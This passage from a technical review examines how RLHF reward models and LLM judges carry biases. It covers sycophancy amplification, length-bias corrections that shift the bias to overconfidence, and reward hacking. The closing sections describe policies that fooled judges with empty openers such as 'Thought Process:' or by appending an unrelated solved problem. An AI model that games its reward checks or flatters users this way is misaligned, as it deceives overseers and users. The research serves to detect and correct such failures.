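Li and Shi had this problem with a reward they wanted the model to learn from. They studied software repair, where a natural way to give partial credit is to reward the share of hidden tests that a repair passes. Adding this partial credit to the reward would have changed nothing on the 48 problems they examined. In two-thirds of them, only one test was failing, so partial credit was the same as the final result. On the rest, all 156 attempts they sampled from a model with 30 billion parameters scored zero.

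The same check works for an unwanted feature. A developer samples several responses per prompt from the starting policy, scores each for the feature, and computes the variance within each group. This requires no training, and it identifies biases that an audit of the judge would flag as serious but that produce no variance in the policy's responses, such as a large bonus for a word the policy never writes.

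If none of 156 responses has a feature, its true rate could still be almost 2%. A sample of that size would have missed the word "Tuesday" 78% of the time, and a developer would need about 1,900 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Variance during training doesn't give much warning either. Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden score peaked within two steps of "silver" taking off. This is mostly because the post defines takeoff as passing 50%, and the variance of a yes/no feature with rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%.

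A behavior that the model never produced can also start to appear when the training data changes. In another of Li and Shi's tasks, an agent had to read an access-control file before it could write to a protected one. The untrained model never read the file, even when the prompt stated the rule, and every method that relied on reward alone failed completely. After the researchers added a single demonstration, the agent learned to solve new examples perfectly. Seeding likewise let the policy learn exploits in the math-judge runs, so a developer who fine-tunes the policy on new examples would have to repeat the check.

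## Sycophancy: a bias measured under the policy's own responses

The planted words had little connection with the quality of the rest of a response, but many features that worry developers are harder to separate from that quality. One example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is wrong. A policy's agreeing answers may also be warmer, clearer or more confident than its other answers, and the judge scores the whole answer. Optimization can therefore increase agreement even if the judge slightly penalizes agreement itself.

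In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases or decreases agreement depends on how reward and agreement vary together across the policy's own responses.

### The amplification condition

The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies something false. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. A policy's sycophancy is the average of A over its responses to these prompts.

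As before, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of β weights each of the starting policy's responses by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this penalty.) The new share of agreeing responses is therefore the average of A · exp(r/β) divided by the average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the starting share leaves

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

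where the covariance and the average E are both over the starting policy's responses to the prompt. The denominator is always positive, so agreement grows exactly when the covariance is positive. This is the amplification condition, and it holds for any strength of optimization.

For a yes/no feature such as agreement, the condition compares m₁, the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses, with m₀, the average over the others. The optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so agreement grows when m₁ exceeds m₀. If the two groups' rewards differed only by a fixed bonus δ, this ratio would be exp(δ/β), as in the earlier odds formula.

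Under weak optimization, β is large compared with the differences in reward, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. If p is the starting share of agreeing responses, the change is then approximately

p(1 − p) · Δ/β.

Δ, the mean reward gap, is the average reward of the policy's agreeing responses minus that of its other responses. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the policy almost always or almost never agrees, because there is then little variation in agreement for optimization to act on.

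A paired audit varies only agreement, whereas the mean gap also includes every other difference between the two groups. The sign of the mean gap also determines the direction of the first GRPO update, at least on average for a single prompt, much as the expected advantage did in the math-judge runs.

The correlation between agreement and score has to be measured within each prompt, because optimization shifts probability among responses to the same prompt. If a policy agrees with the user more often on easy questions, where all its answers score well, the pooled responses would show a positive correlation even if agreeing didn't raise the score on any single question.

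### A judge that penalizes agreement and can still increase it

In a constructed example, a judge gives 2 points for a clear, well-explained answer and subtracts 0.3 for agreeing with the user. An auditor who compares pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user would measure a bias of −0.3.

But suppose that 70% of the policy's agreeing answers are good, compared with 40% of its other answers. The agreeing answers then average 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 points and the others 0.8, so the mean gap is +0.3. If half of the policy's answers agree at the start, the exponential formula gives these results:

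| KL penalty β | Share of agreeing answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| No optimization | 50% |
| 2 | 52.9% |
| 1 | 53.3% |
| 0.5 | 48.5% |
| 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 8% |

The mean gap predicts the right direction when optimization is weak. Once optimization strengthens past about β = 0.57, the audit predicts the right direction and the mean gap does not.

Agreement stops growing because optimization also improves the answers that don't agree. At β of about 1.2, 92% of agreeing answers and 77% of the others are good. This quality advantage is worth 0.3 points, which cancels the penalty for agreeing. At higher β, the advantage shrinks, and good answers that don't agree (2 points) become more common relative to good answers that do (1.7 points). Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, as optimization strengthens, agreement changes at a rate equal to the covariance of agreement and reward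 under the current policy. A mean gap measured on the starting policy can therefore become outdated during training.

The late fall in agreement also requires the policy to write some good answers that disagree with the user. On a prompt where it never does, the best available answer agrees, so even strong optimization would increase agreement.

Best-of-N is more complicated because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Shapira and colleagues show that it changes agreement by N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. In the example, keeping the better of two answers lowers agreement to 46% even though the mean gap is positive, because only the 0.3-point penalty separates equally good answers. But real scores also vary for other reasons. If this variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best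 of two raises agreement to about 54%, while the best of 16 lowers it to about 43%.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, observed a similar reversal with four real reward models. The models preferred the response with a certain marker in only 13% to 30% of paired tests. During best-of-N selection, however, they gave responses with the marker higher average scores, and the marker became more common.

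Even the −0.3 can be hard to measure. An auditor usually has a language model rewrite an answer to change one feature, but the rewriting can also change the style. *RATE* (2024) therefore rewrites the answer a second time to restore the original feature and compares the two rewritten versions. Its estimates for features such as length differed significantly from those based on a single rewrite. The second rewrite makes the audit more accurate, but the audit still measures the effect of agreement alone.

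### From labelers' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also ask what in the human comparisons produces a positive mean gap. Take one agreeing response y₁ and one other response y₀ at random from the policy's responses to a prompt. Let P be the probability that a labeler prefers y₁. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds of that preference over all such pairs:

B = E[log(P/(1 − P))].

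Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two responses' scores. If labelers' choices fit that model, a sufficiently flexible reward model with unlimited data learns exactly these differences. Averaging them over the mixed pairs gives the mean gap, so B = Δ. Agreement then changes by about p(1 − p) · B/β if optimization is weak, a condition the earlier steps don't require.

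B differs from a win rate. Suppose labelers prefer 90% of the agreeing responses with probability 0.6, and the other 10%, which are terrible, with probability 0.01. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09 because labelers reject the terrible ones so strongly. Weak optimization would therefore reduce agreement, although someone looking only at the win rate would expect it to increase.

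When labelers' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, B and Δ can have different signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is about 0.32 and Δ is about −0.07. They also prove that a large enough B still guarantees a positive Δ. If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by an average of 3 percentage points, the guarantee requires B to exceed about 0.33. B would be about that large if labelers preferred the agreeing response 58% of the time in every pair.

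Labelers might favor agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The second cause should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data produces more sycophantic models, but they don't test it.

### How often real reward models favor agreement

The experiments used factual questions from sources such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with the model told to support the user and 64 with it told to be accurate and to correct mistakes. They scored the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

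The mean gap was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar rates for all three reward models. It was positive slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer.

This also means that the reward models scored correction higher on most prompts. Optimization could reduce sycophancy overall even with positive gaps on 30% to 40% of prompts, because the effect depends on the sizes of the gaps and on how often the policy agrees on each prompt. Some of the positive gaps may also be due to chance. With 64 responses in each group, the standard error of a gap is about 0.18 times the standard deviation within a group, so a prompt with no true gap could easily appear to have one.

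To test the forecast, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a separate policy based on Llama 3, selecting responses with the same reward model. Agreement rose with N on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. A PPO-trained version of the policy also agreed with users more often than the version before PPO. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers used an existing open-source model and don't show that its training reward had the gaps they measured.

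The theory requires measuring the gap on the policy's own responses, but the researchers measured it on responses that other models wrote to order. The forecast still had the right direction, though it predicted only the direction and only for best-of-N. This is encouraging for static audits, since a fixed set of varied responses to the same prompt may be informative about a policy that didn't write them.

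The instructions could also have changed more than agreement. An instruction to support the user may produce more enthusiastic answers, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. They used two models to write the responses, which makes it less likely that the gap was specific to one model, but both models received the same instructions.

### A penalty that keeps agreement at its starting level

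Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. They choose the policy that is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. In terms of the KL penalty β, the solution is

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀)).

In the constructed example with β = 1, λ is about 0.13. Adding it to the judge's existing penalty of 0.3 brings agreement back from 53.3% to 50% and lowers the share of good answers from 89.2% to 88.8%. With β = 2, λ would have to be about 0.23, and with β = 0.5 it would be zero because agreement is already falling. A penalty tuned for one strength of optimization can be wrong for another.

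The small loss of quality depends on the assumption that the developer can detect agreement perfectly. In practice, a second model would have to decide whether the user's belief is false and whether the response endorses it. The policy could then learn to exploit that model's errors, for example by endorsing a false claim indirectly. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of compute. They suggest a single λ for all prompts, which keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Either version only returns the policy to its starting level of sycophancy.

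They didn't test the correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. This result supports the general approach, but it doesn't show that the proposed penalty preserves more quality than a simpler one.

### Is the bias in the judge or in the policy?

Shapira and colleagues reason that optimization can amplify a bias but not create it, so its source must lie in the learned reward. The constructed example shows that this is too strong. The mean gap there has two parts:

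Δ = −0.3 + 2 × (0.7 − 0.4).

The first is the effect of agreement itself on the judge's score. The second combines a reward for quality, which the developer presumably wants, with the policy's tendency to write better answers when it agrees. If half the answers in each group were good, the same judge's mean gap would be −0.3, and agreement would fall from the start.

Growth in agreement might not be exploitation. If the true goal also gives 2 points for a good answer but neither rewards nor penalizes agreement, the true mean gap is +0.6, and weak optimization of the true goal would raise agreement more than the same optimization against the judge. If the true goal subtracts 1 point for agreeing, the true mean gap is −0.4 and the judge's penalty is too small. The audit result and the trained policy are the same in both cases, so a developer has to decide how many points an answer should lose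 for agreeing before attributing the growth to a flaw in the judge.

To reduce sycophancy, a developer can penalize agreement more heavily, or first teach the policy to disagree well, so that its agreeing answers are no longer better than its disagreeing ones. The second remedy requires no change to the judge.

Evidence from real models suggests that much sycophancy arises before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy with three benchmarks at successive stages of training in three open model families. Before preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

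The three families used DPO or a similar method at this stage, so these numbers don't rule out a strong effect from reinforcement learning against a sycophantic judge. Some scores also had little room to rise. SmolLM3, for example, agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training.

OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a further stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally come from checking answers. This increase may have little to do with a preference for agreement, because rewarding correct answers would not obviously favor agreement on matters of opinion. But this is a single comparison, and the corresponding increase for Tülu 3 was only 1.5 points.

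Where sycophancy originates also depends on its kind. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every model that had only been through initial training already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to drop an answer after a bare objection was largely absent from those models but present in every version with further training. A mean gap measured with one kind of prompt might therefore be a poor guide to the gap with the other kind.

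Preference data can also increase sycophancy without containing open flattery. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), training OLMo 3 on neutral preference pairs made it more sycophantic. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase. The researchers conclude that the model learned from a difference between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. An auditor who looked only for open flattery in the chosen responses could therefore miss the cause.

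In other cases the judge clearly has the bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that when a rubric describes supportiveness as validation, deference or reluctance to correct the user, GRPO can amplify the rubric's bias toward agreement. A paired audit of that judge should detect the bias, because the judge rewards agreement directly.

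## Length bias: removed on the audit set, back under optimization

A developer who finds a bias in a judge can try to remove it before training a model against the judge, then repeat the audit to check that it is gone. Researchers have corrected length bias more often than any other. With one common kind of correction, the judge passes the repeated audit automatically, but a policy optimized against the corrected judge can still be worse than one optimized against the original.

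### An audit of five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five public reward models. One is a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model. The other four are newer, and most rank near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Three of these are Skywork models that share a training process but not a base model, and the fourth is from AllenAI.

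To measure length bias, the team collected three answers to each grade-school math problem: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often with and without padding. The DeBERTa model usually chose the correct answer when it was padded but did no better than chance without padding. Several newer models were biased against length, and chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

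| Feature | Test | Result before correction | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Pad the correct answer | All five biased, in differing directions | Narrowed the gap |
| Hedging | Add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Reduced the bias in all five |
| Answer order | Move the correct option | Deviations of 2% to 28% between positions | Reduced the bias in three |
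| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | Favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases | Also reduced agreement with correct users, or had other costs |
| Writing style | Correlate scores with similarity to one language model's style | About 0.1 on average, up to 0.4 for single models | The researchers argue that a simple correction can't work |

The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right when the user didn't suggest an answer, so errors it would have made anyway can't explain the result.

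Even the direction of a length bias depends on the audit set. Skywork-Llama-8B was among the models that penalized padding on the math problems, but on RewardBench 2 its scores correlated positively with length (0.27). These results are compatible because the math test holds the question and the correctness of the answer fixed, while the RewardBench 2 correlation covers many prompts and includes long answers that are better because they contain more.

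### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a bias by editing the reward model's internal activations. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and its last layer computes the score from h. The researchers record h for pairs such as the padded and unpadded answers. The average difference between the two groups, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. They then replace h with

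h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, the edit removes the component of h along p. If the last layer is linear with weights v, the edit lowers the score by α(v · p)(p · h), a multiple of one measured feature, p · h.

Combining all three corrections (length, order and hedging) lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. On the same benchmark, the length correction reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07.

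The right strength varies between reward models, though. In another test, the team added a stated confidence level (low, medium or high) to each answer and measured the correlation between the level a reward model favored and whether the model had identified the right answer. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. That model's original preference for confident answers was partly justified, so the full correction removed useful information along with the bias.

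### Why the corrected judge passes the audit

Lamparth and colleagues study a general form of such corrections. Let r be the judge's score and Φ the list of features φ₁, …, φ_K that the developer measures, such as length and expressed confidence. The judge's linear reliance on these features is

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr],

where E is the average over the audit set. These are the coefficients from a least-squares fit, so the score splits into

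r = g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K + remainder,

and the average product of the remainder with each feature is zero on the audit set. To correct for length (φ₁), the developer subtracts g₁φ₁ from the score. A second fit on the same audit set then gives a coefficient of exactly zero for length and leaves the others unchanged. This happens with any judge and any audit set, even one made of random text, so the zero shows only that the subtraction was done correctly.

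Training shifts the policy's probability among its own responses, where length may relate to the other features differently than it does in the audit set. Removing the reward for length can therefore change how confident or accurate the policy's answers are, even though the correction left every other coefficient unchanged.

Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy optimized against the corrected judge with the one optimized against the original, and they distinguish four outcomes. They call a feature spurious if the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. A removal is successful if the true reward rises and no other spurious feature changes. It is a contaminated success if the true reward rises but another spurious feature changes. If another spurious feature changes and the true reward doesn't rise, the outcome is bias substitution. If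 the true reward falls and no other spurious feature changes, it is overcorrection.

### Four starting policies and one audit

The impossibility theorem shows that no metric computed on the audit set can distinguish these outcomes in general. It covers every metric that depends only on the joint distribution of the original judge's scores, the corrected scores, the true reward and the features on that set, including ranking accuracy, win rates and linear reliance. Including the true reward makes the result stronger, since real auditors seldom know it.

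For the proof, the researchers construct four starting policies that lead to different outcomes while everything the auditor can measure stays the same. Take three features, length, confidence and quality, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in the starting policy's responses. The judge's score is their sum, but the true reward is quality alone. Suppose the responses follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. For a linear reward c · y, the exponential formula for the optimum gives

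π*(y) ∝ exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + c · y/β).

Completing the square shows that this is also a normal distribution, with the same covariance and mean Σc/β. Correcting for length changes c from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), so each feature's mean changes by −ρ/β, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length in the starting policy's responses.

With β = 1 and correlations chosen for illustration, the four outcomes are:

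| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful removal |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by 1 in all four rows, as the developer intended. The audit set, the judge and the correction are the same in every row, so the audit scores must be the same too. The audit measures the judge perfectly here, because a least-squares fit recovers the coefficients of a linear score from any adequate set of responses. But it does not measure how the features vary together in the responses of the policy that will be trained.

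Real judges also aren't linear, so the correction depends on the audit set. In another constructed case, the judge's score includes both length and its square. If the audit responses have an average length of 0, the fitted coefficient is 1 and the correction reduces the reward for length. If their average length is −1.5, the coefficient is about −1.4 and the correction increases that reward. In the simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the first correction lowered the true reward by 0.10 and the second raised it by 0.14, with the same judge, starting policy and true goal.

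The framework assumes that the rewards and features are bounded on the starting policy's responses, and that no feature duplicates a combination of the others. It also assumes that for nearly every response in the audit set, some other response differs in only one feature. Ordinary text can violate this because features can constrain each other. A ten-character answer, for example, can't contain 20 exclamation marks. The theory covers only a single exchange between user and model, and it assumes that training reaches the KL-penalized optimum exactly.

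### What measuring the optimized policies adds

A companion theorem shows that a developer can always tell the four outcomes apart if they also measure the true reward and every listed spurious feature under both optimized policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the averages of these measurements. In practice, the theorem serves as a list of what to measure. The measurements are demanding because someone has to supply the true reward, or a good substitute for it, and decide in advance which features count as spurious.

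Even then, the test covers only the features on the list, so it would miss a policy's shift toward a feature that nobody measured. It could also miss a change in a listed feature if the average stayed the same, as might happen if half the answers became much more confident and the other half much less so.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B for 600 steps. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

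As λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 but became a worse guide to whether it was right, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65.

Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level in the runs without a length penalty, so the penalty caused the damage. Fein and colleagues had found in an audit that the same reward model favored direct answers over hedged ones, yet 600 steps of training against it raised the policy's stated confidence only when the researchers penalized length. The comparison is imperfect because hedging in an answer and stated confidence are different measures.

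Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as substitution. On their account, a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words, and reward models already favor confident answers. But confidence rose much less than accuracy fell. If both averages cover the same questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from the drop in accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers left less room to work out or recall the facts. Much of the overconfidence would then come from the model not lowering its confidence as it became less accurate. Only the rise in confidence is direct evidence of substitution, though a developer would want to know about the damage under either explanation.

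The experiment also differs from the theory in that the researchers chose the penalties by hand instead of estimating them from an audit set. The runs therefore show that correcting for length can do harm, but they don't show that these particular corrections had passed an audit.

The linear example suggests that we could predict such side effects by measuring how other features vary with length in language models' responses. Lamparth and colleagues measured how sycophancy varies with length in 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore increase sycophancy. In the GRPO runs, though, the policy's tendency to abandon an answer under pressure from the user did not change significantly.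 The two tests measure different kinds of sycophancy, so this is only weak evidence against the prediction.

### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues then tested two published length corrections on the same five reward models. One was the activation edit by Fein and colleagues. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) introduced the other, which fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. The tests used best-of-N selection with 64 candidates per prompt on two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school math) and AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests. The AlpacaEval win rates below are adjusted for length.

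| Measurement | Curve subtraction | Activation edit |
|---|---|---|
| Score–length correlation within AlpacaEval prompts | Negative for all four newer models, and stronger than before for three | Average size fell from 0.10 to 0.04 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | Better for two models, worse for two | Better for four of five |
| Score–length correlation within GSM8K problems | Positive for all five, and stronger than before for the four newer models | Average size fell from 0.076 to 0.007 |
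| GSM8K accuracy | Fell by 3.6 points for one model | Average rose from 62.1% to 62.8% |

By the usual audit measure, curve subtraction clearly worked. It reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval prompts together. But selection gave mixed results, and two of the declines in performance were too large to attribute to sampling error.

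As with sycophancy, pooling prompts can hide what happens within each one. Suppose half the prompts call for answers of about 400 words and the other half for about 200, and the judge scores answers to the first half 2 points higher. Within each prompt, lengths vary with a standard deviation of 50 words and have no effect on the score. The pooled data then show a gain of 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that trend brings the pooled correlation to zero, but among responses to the same prompt, each extra 100 words now lowers the score by 0.8 points. Best-of-N would therefore favor shorter answers, even though length did not affect selection under the original judge.

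The same problem should arise under GRPO, so Lamparth and colleagues also define a version of linear reliance that first subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and features.

The activation edit did better partly because the researchers fitted it on data closer to the data it was used on. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues estimated a new direction from 293 separate AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from the math problems. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so the correction that did better here is their own, and an independent test would be useful.

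### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had successfully removed a bias.

The true reward fell in at least one setting in five works, although the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-N tests above. Another 12 measured the trained or selected responses and reported an improvement, but did not report changes across a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true performance. No work measured confidence in the optimized policy's responses, although a length penalty is especially likely to affect it.

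Those 12 works are still real evidence that the corrections helped, and a developer who cares mainly about overall quality might reasonably accept an improvement that comes with side effects. Hardly any of the surveyed works looked for side effects, so the survey can't show how common they are.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no audit score can guarantee a successful removal for every starting policy, but it doesn't estimate how often a good score would be wrong for the policies developers actually train. The proof requires four policies with quite different correlations between length and quality, and real policies trained on similar data may not differ that much.

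An audit score can therefore help predict what a model will exploit, but the prediction can be wrong. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy on stored pairs predicted outcomes moderately well, and in the math-judge runs, false-positive rates ruled out most of the harmless patterns. In the best-of-N tests, the activation edit passed its audits and then improved AlpacaEval results for four of the five reward models.

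Lamparth and colleagues note that the impossibility result also requires the audit set to differ from the starting policy's own responses. Standard reward model benchmarks meet this condition, but a developer can sample an audit set from the policy instead. In the linear example, those samples would contain the correlations that determine the outcome. More generally, if the responses are grouped by prompt and their true rewards are known, the developer can weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate the ideal optimum without training anything.

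That estimate works only for mild optimization. The number of samples needed grows roughly as the exponential of the KL divergence, so 64 responses per prompt would support an estimate up to about 4 nats, and 10 nats would require around 22,000. The sample also can't include behaviors that the starting policy almost never produces.

Some of the failures under best-of-N could also be detected without any selection. The correlation between score and length within each prompt, measured on fixed candidates, showed that curve subtraction had made the bias worse for most of the newer models. A developer who had measured it could have rejected the correction for those models. The failure of the pooled correlation is therefore a reason to improve audits as well as to test under optimization.

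### The recommended tests

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction optimize against the corrected judge, using best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run, then report the changes in true performance and in other features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The developer also needs a run against the original judge to separate the effect of the correction from that of optimization in general.

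They also recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after the correction. Subtracting a feature can shrink or enlarge the differences between scores, which has the same effect as changing β under a fixed KL penalty. A corrected judge might seem safer only because it pushes the policy less hard. This wouldn't show up in rankings of responses, since multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the rankings unchanged.

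The tests should include at least two starting policies from different model families, because changing the starting policy alone produces the theorem's four outcomes. If the true reward falls, the developer can try subtracting only part of the feature's contribution. If some partial correction does better than no correction, the full correction was probably too strong. If no partial correction does better, the feature may have carried real information about quality, and a weaker correction won't fix the problem.

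These tests take more resources than a repeated audit, and tracking more features makes false alarms more likely. With three unaffected features, each tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they consider a missed substitution worse than a false alarm.

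## Exploits that no fixed response set contained

An auditor can list length and confidence as features to test in advance, even if the audit then measures them on the wrong responses. Nobody had listed certain other exploits before a policy produced them in training. Testing a judge for a known exploit is usually easy, but whether a wider audit could have included it beforehand depends on the kind of flaw.

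### A policy that answered with two words

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that the reasoning openers, which Lyu and colleagues later seeded in their policies, were discovered in a failed training run. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each answer with a reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting policy surged. On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy answered with only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and the judge accepted about 90% of all its answers.

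After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten empty answers to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were opening words or phrases in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The table compares the results with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test for judges that work from a reference answer.

| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one string on one question set |
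|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-RLVR, fine-tuned as a judge | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how often they would accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judge differ by less than a percentage point in accuracy on VerifyBench, but the larger model accepted about 60 times as many empty answers.

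A list of empty answers would also have had to include the right wording to reveal the exploit. On competition problems, general-verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time, so an auditor who tried only "Solution" would have found almost nothing.

The policy converged almost completely on "Thought process:", even though Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Solution" slightly more often (82% versus 79%, averaged over the five question sets). The policy probably produced "Thought process:" more often to begin with. Elsewhere in the study, the team prompted the model to "give your thought process", and similar wording in training would have encouraged the phrase. This explanation is untested, because the training questions were different and nobody measured how often the policy produced each phrase at the start.

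The judge's own prompt mattered even more. When the researchers removed the question, leaving only the answer and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder ones. They suggest that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the submitted answer. Of the two verifiers that Huang and colleagues compared, only the exploited one had the question in its prompt. The prompt may therefore explain more of the difference between them than the fine-tuning does, although both verifiers were far smaller than this judge.

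Zhao and colleagues then trained more robust judges. They cut off 20,000 model-written solutions after the first sentence, labeled them incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges accepted the ten strings less than 1% of the time on average, although none of those strings was in the added data. The researchers don't report training a policy against the new judges, so their results don't show whether a policy would find some other string that the judges accept.

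Huang and colleagues also wrote their list of worthless answers only after a policy had exploited a verifier. Much of what an auditor can now check in advance therefore comes from earlier training runs.

### A solved problem after the wrong answer

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models, which are judges that check a solution step by step. Another language model supplied the training labels by checking each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step. The best of these judges scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 cases in which a judge must find the first wrong step. GPT-4o scored 61.9.

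The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO against three judges. One gave only a final verdict, another also gave a verdict on each step, and the third wrote out its reasons as well. The reward was always the final verdict.

The policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, the task was to find how many minutes a walk would take. The policy answered 2.5 (the correct answer was 204), then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and received full reward. Against the two step-checking judges, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps. Against the verdict-only judge, training progressed smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed. Accuracy on the test problems fell to near zero with all three judges.

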